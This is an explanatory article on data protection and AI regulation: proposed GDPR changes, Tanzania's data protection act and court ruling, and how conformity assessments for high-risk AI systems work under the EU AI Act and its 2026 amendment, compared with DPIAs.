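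The Commission presented the GDPR changes alongside separate amendments to the AI Act. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act amendments on 7 May 2026, but by June the GDPR changes were lagging well behind, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

The main argument of *The thin red line* would hold even under the Commission's version, since the duties of fairness, accuracy and transparency would still apply. These duties would arguably matter more if lenders could automate more refusals, because more customers would depend on them and on the safeguards in Article 22(3) to correct wrong decisions.

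### Tanzania's data protection law

Demetzou also worked on Tanzania, which was outside the 2023 comparison. IAPP's *FPF publishes overview of Tanzania's PIPA* credits her and Mercy King'Ori, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), with an analysis of the country's first comprehensive data protection law. The president signed the law on 27 November 2022, making Tanzania the 35th African country with such a law. FPF's analysis, *Tanzania’s Personal Information Protection Act*, translates the law's name from Swahili; later English reports call it the Personal Data Protection Act.

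Much of the Act would be familiar to a European lawyer. Organisations must have a legitimate purpose, keep data accurate and secure, and delete or anonymise them when the purpose ends. They generally need written consent to process sensitive data, which includes children's data and financial transactions as well as health and religion. A new commission registers organisations, investigates complaints and can impose administrative fines of up to 100 million shillings, then about $42,600.

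King'Ori and Demetzou noted that the Tanzanian Act requires every controller, and every processor (a body that handles data on a controller's behalf), to appoint a data protection officer. The GDPR requires one only in certain cases, such as for public authorities and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring. On the Tanzanian Act's wording, even a village pharmacy with a list of customers needs an officer. The Act also sets no threshold for registration, unlike in Kenya. It is hard to see how a small commission could enforce either duty against every shop, though King'Ori and Demetzou do not discuss this.

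They also found it unusual that people must go through the commission to have an organisation correct or delete inaccurate data, and that the Act expressly lets people sign contracts allowing a company to profit from their data in advertising. Organisations must collect data directly from the person where they can, a rule found in Kenya but few other countries. The commission and the communications minister have wide discretion to refuse transfers abroad even when the conditions are met.

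Section 36 covers automated decisions, and the authors saw it as a departure from the GDPR. A Tanzanian has to ask the controller not to make a significant decision about her by solely automated means, whereas in the EU the controller must refrain without being asked. If a controller in Tanzania makes such a decision, it must inform her, and she can ask it to reconsider.

The exceptions widen the difference. Section 36 does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when any law permits it or when the person has consented. The GDPR has similar exceptions but keeps the right to human intervention in contract and consent cases. A borrower in Tanzania whose lender relies on the contract exception can still ask for the reasons under Section 33 but has no right under Section 36 to have the refusal reconsidered.

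The analysis appeared before the Act took effect on 1 May 2023. The president inaugurated the commission in April 2024, and a month later the High Court ruled on a petition by the human rights advocate Tito Magoti against thirteen sections of the Act. Biometric Update's *Court orders changes to Tanzania’s data protection law* reports that he succeeded on two. The judges found that Section 22(3) made it an offence to collect data by "unlawful means" but did not say what those means were. They also found parts of Section 23(3), which lists exceptions to direct collection, ambiguous.

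King'Ori and Demetzou had reviewed the Section 23(3) exceptions and noted that the Act did not define "publicly available" data. The judges objected to two other exceptions, apparently those for cases where direct collection is impossible or might affect its purpose. They gave the government one year, until May 2025, to amend the provisions, or the provisions would be struck from the Act.

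## Conformity assessments under the EU AI Act

Demetzou's main publications on the AI Act explain the conformity assessment, the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The Act sets its strictest requirements short of a ban for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. The provider is normally responsible for the assessment. A provider is a body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer is a body that uses the system under its authority.

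Conformity assessments come from product safety law. Manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices were familiar with them, and with the CE mark that declares a product compliant, long before the AI Act. The Act extends the procedure to software that may never injure anyone but can affect whether someone gets or keeps a job.

### Three texts from FPF

The earliest text is a Future of Privacy Forum blog post about the 2021 draft, *Introduction to the Conformity Assessment under the draft EU AI Act*, which compares the conformity assessment with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A listing on the Forum's site dates the post to 12 August 2022. The post names no author but credits Lee Matheson and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna as "Editors and Contributors".

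Demetzou may well have written the post. Some of its sentences on when a provider needs an assessment reappear almost word for word in the guide she published fifteen months later, and its comparison with the DPIA is close to her doctoral subject. But colleagues at a think tank often reuse each other's text, so the post is weaker evidence of her views than the guides, which carry her name.

*Conformity Assessments Under the proposed EU AI Act* (Demetzou and Rovilos, 2023) sets out the procedure in four steps. Demetzou and Rovilos wrote it while the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, and noted where the two institutions' versions differed. In April 2025, Serban and colleagues updated the guide to the final text and kept the four steps.

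FPF published both editions with OneTrust, a company that sells software for managing privacy and AI risk. The last page of the 2025 edition describes OneTrust's platform and states that it has more than 14,000 customers. Such a company benefits when others find compliance complicated, but the guides mostly restate the Act and cite article numbers, so readers can check them against the law. They contain very little about whether the assessment works, as is usual for how-to guides.

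### Whether, when and by whom

When a company sells an employer a tool that scores job applicants' CVs, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

In the guide's first step, the company checks whether it must do an assessment. It considers whether the tool is an AI system, which the Act defines roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A tool that has learned from past hiring decisions qualifies, but a filter that only discards applications without a telephone number probably does not.

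The company then asks whether the tool is high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment under its own safety law. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, law enforcement, essential services and employment. A CV-screening tool falls under employment.

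Some systems that would otherwise be classed as high-risk are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. Under Article 6(3), this exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. A tool that rates applicants on their work history almost certainly does, so a vendor could not exempt it by describing CV scoring as preparation.

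This exception makes part of the 2022 post out of date. The post contrasted the DPIA, where the controller judges whether the risk is high, with a draft AI Act that gave providers no such discretion, whereas the final Act gives them some. A provider that considers its Annex III system not high-risk must document its reasons before selling it and register the system in an EU database, but must show the authorities those reasons only if they ask. The Parliament had wanted providers to notify the authorities and explain their reasons.

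Finally, the company asks whether it is the responsible party. Usually it is, but the duty can pass to an employer that puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it, because that employer becomes a provider. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants most likely becomes a provider too, because it has turned a system that was not high-risk into one that is. Small firms could easily do this without realising that they had taken on a provider's duties.

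The company must finish the assessment before it puts the tool on the EU market or into service, and repeat it after a substantial modification. This is a change that the company did not foresee in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the tool's intended purpose. The company would need a new assessment if it later adapted the tool to recommend dismissals, but not if the tool kept learning from new applications in a way that the company planned, assessed and documented at the start. The rule is workable, but it relies on the company predicting how a learning system will change.

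The third step settles who does the work. For most uses in Annex III, including employment, Article 43(2) prescribes an internal assessment, which means that the provider assesses itself. It checks three things:

- that it has a quality management system, the written policies and procedures under which it designs, tests and monitors the tool;
- that the technical documentation shows compliance with the Act's requirements;
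- that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and attaches the CE mark, which can be digital.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. A provider of a biometric system needs one unless it has fully applied the relevant technical standards, in which case it can choose to do the assessment internally. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, issues a certificate for a limited period and carries out periodic audits. AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product.

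Article 43(2) puts law enforcement and migration systems under internal assessment, as does the guide's table, but a sentence in the guide's text suggests that certain systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities must have an outside assessment. The special rule for these authorities concerns biometric systems, for which a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

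### The seven requirements

The fourth step is the assessment itself. The provider has to show that the system meets seven requirements:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** the provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them as far as is technically feasible, and tests the system.
- **Data (Article 10):** the data for training and testing must be relevant, representative, checked for errors and as complete as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
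- **Technical documentation (Article 11):** the provider records how it built the system and how the system works.
- **Record-keeping (Article 12):** the system logs events automatically, and the provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Transparency (Article 13):** instructions tell the deployer what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it may go wrong.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** a competent person must be able to understand the output, override it and stop the system.
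- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15):** the system performs consistently and withstands errors and attacks.

The data requirement may be the hardest to meet for the CV tool. If the company trained it on ten years of hiring records from firms that mostly chose men, the tool could learn to prefer men even if the records contained no errors. The company would have to look for that pattern and correct it.

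Much of this wording is open to interpretation. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy without giving a figure, and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to make such terms concrete. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" with the same effect.

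After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs under Article 72, and deployers must tell the provider about malfunctions. For example, the employer might report that the tool rejects nearly every applicant over fifty. If the provider has reason to think that the tool no longer complies, it must make the tool compliant again, withdraw it or recall it, and inform those affected in the supply chain.

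### The comparison with the DPIA

The 2022 post compares the two assessments under five headings. The table gives its comparison with the final Act's terms.

| | DPIA | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The controller | Normally the provider |
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk | An AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, with or without personal data |
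| Scope | A particular processing operation, including its necessity and proportionality | The design and development of a system |
| Content | Risks to people's rights and freedoms, their likelihood and severity, and measures against them | Compliance with the Act's requirements |
| Aim | To make the controller decide on the basis of risk and account for the decision | To guarantee that the measures prescribed by law are in place |

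The contrast in content is slightly overstated. The post lists only six requirements and omits risk management, which comes first in both guides. Under Article 9, the provider also has to identify risks to fundamental rights and decide how to address them, which is much like part of a DPIA. The provider does this for a product that many customers may use, whereas the controller does it for its own processing.

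In the CV example, the company carries out the conformity assessment. The employer is the controller of the applicants' data and almost certainly needs a DPIA, since the tool's scores can decide whether they get a job. If the company only handles the data on the employer's behalf, it does not need a DPIA for that processing. If it also trains the tool on applicants' data for its own purposes, it is the controller for the training and may need its own DPIA. An employer that builds a tool in-house and puts it into service does both assessments.

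The post suggests that the provider's findings on data quality and cybersecurity can be used in the deployer's DPIA. Article 26(9) of the final Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they carry out a DPIA. For example, a provider might warn in the instructions that its tool is less accurate for people with career gaps. The employer can then record this in its DPIA as a risk of unfair rejection, estimate how many of its applicants have such gaps, and decide to have a recruiter read those applicants' CVs in full.

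An employer could use a recruitment tool unlawfully even if the tool has passed its conformity assessment. The company that provides the tool doesn't know how long the employer will keep the scores, whether recruiters have time to disagree with them, or whether the employer needs such a tool for thirty applications a year.

Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to have the deployer, here the employer, explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects her. Serban and colleagues point out that this right depends partly on whether the provider designed the system to be transparent. If the tool shows the recruiter only a score of 42 out of 100, the employer will struggle to tell her anything useful.

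### Does the Act fill a gap?

The three texts are mostly descriptive. The post's most interesting judgement is that the AI Act "might thus fill in a gap" between the responsibilities of providers and those of controllers. Only the controller has to carry out a DPIA, but an employer that buys a CV tool usually has no access to the training data and few people who could examine it. The conformity assessment requires the provider, which chose the data, to check it.

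That modest argument seems right, but it concerns who checks the system and leaves open whether anyone assesses its effects on people's rights as a whole. The legal consultancy AWO (2023) concluded in an opinion on the draft Act that neither the DPIA nor the provider's duties required a comprehensive advance assessment of the risks to fundamental rights. It found that some AI systems could seriously affect rights without triggering a DPIA, and that in practice DPIAs were likely to focus on data security and confidentiality.

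The final Act partly answers this by requiring a separate fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for some credit and insurance purposes. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR’s DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) examines how deployers could reuse material from a DPIA for this assessment. A city council that screened applicants with the CV tool would have to do one, but an ordinary private employer would not. For that employer, much still depends on how broadly it interprets "rights and freedoms" in its DPIA, the question Demetzou took up in her doctoral research.

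### Self-assessment and standards

In its draft, the Commission defended internal assessment by arguing that providers have the expertise to judge their own systems. The 2022 post reports this reasoning and calls the providers' expertise "arguably" stronger, but does not consider their conflict of interest. The company that sells the CV tool loses money if it finds a serious fault shortly before launch, and nobody outside the company has to approve its conclusion.

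Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, accepted conformity assessment as a form of auditing but wanted stronger institutional safeguards for assessments based on internal checks. They also called for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes the internal procedure as first-party auditing and argues for a wider audit system that includes civil society. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, favoured outside assessment for more kinds of system.

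Outside assessment has problems too. The provider generally chooses its notified body, which gives the assessor some reason to please its customer. Europe has also been slow to set up the national framework for these assessments, and small providers might wait a long time if every high-risk system needed a certificate. Internal assessment is easier to defend if authorities regularly ask for the documentation and know how to test it, because they can then order a provider to fix missing or incomplete documentation, or take the system off the market.

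The guides present standards more favorably, and Serban and colleagues expect them to bring uniformity and reliability. Standards would help a provider that doesn't know how representative its data must be. But whoever writes the standard decides much of what "representative" means, and a committee of technical experts may be poorly placed to decide how much unequal treatment of job applicants is tolerable. The stakes are higher for biometric systems, because a provider that fully applies the standards can avoid outside assessment. The Commission does review the standards before they take legal effect. Without standards, each provider would interpret the vague terms for itself, which would be little better for applicants.

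### The 2026 amendment

The guides' timetable is out of date. Demetzou and Rovilos expected the Act to apply in late 2025. Serban and colleagues gave 2 August 2026 for most high-risk duties and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites the late arrival of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects the change, and FPF has updated its timeline, but the 2025 guide still has the old dates.

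The procedure in the guide still holds for the CV tool. The amendment replaced only paragraph 3 of Article 43, which covers AI in regulated products, so employment systems remain under internal assessment. The new paragraph clarifies that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI, if the product's own safety law lets it rely on standards instead. To use that option, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies that already work under those product laws can assess AI systems on certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

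The changes also let small and medium-sized companies, and firms somewhat above that size, use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission will publish a voluntary template for monitoring after sale instead of a binding one. Machinery, which the guide's table includes among the products assessed under Article 43(3), moves to rules under its own safety law.

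The amendment also replaces Article 10(5), the provision on sensitive data that Demetzou raised at the 2022 Brussels symposium, with a new Article 4a. This article still lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, and extends the permission, with the same safeguards, to deployers and to other AI systems. The employer could therefore use data on applicants' ethnic origin to test whether the CV tool discriminates, but only if this was strictly necessary and no other data would do.

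The amendment also clarifies an existing grace period that could matter more to applicants than the new dates. If the company lawfully puts the CV tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. The company could keep this exemption for years if it leaves the model alone, but will probably lose it quickly if it updates the software every few months.
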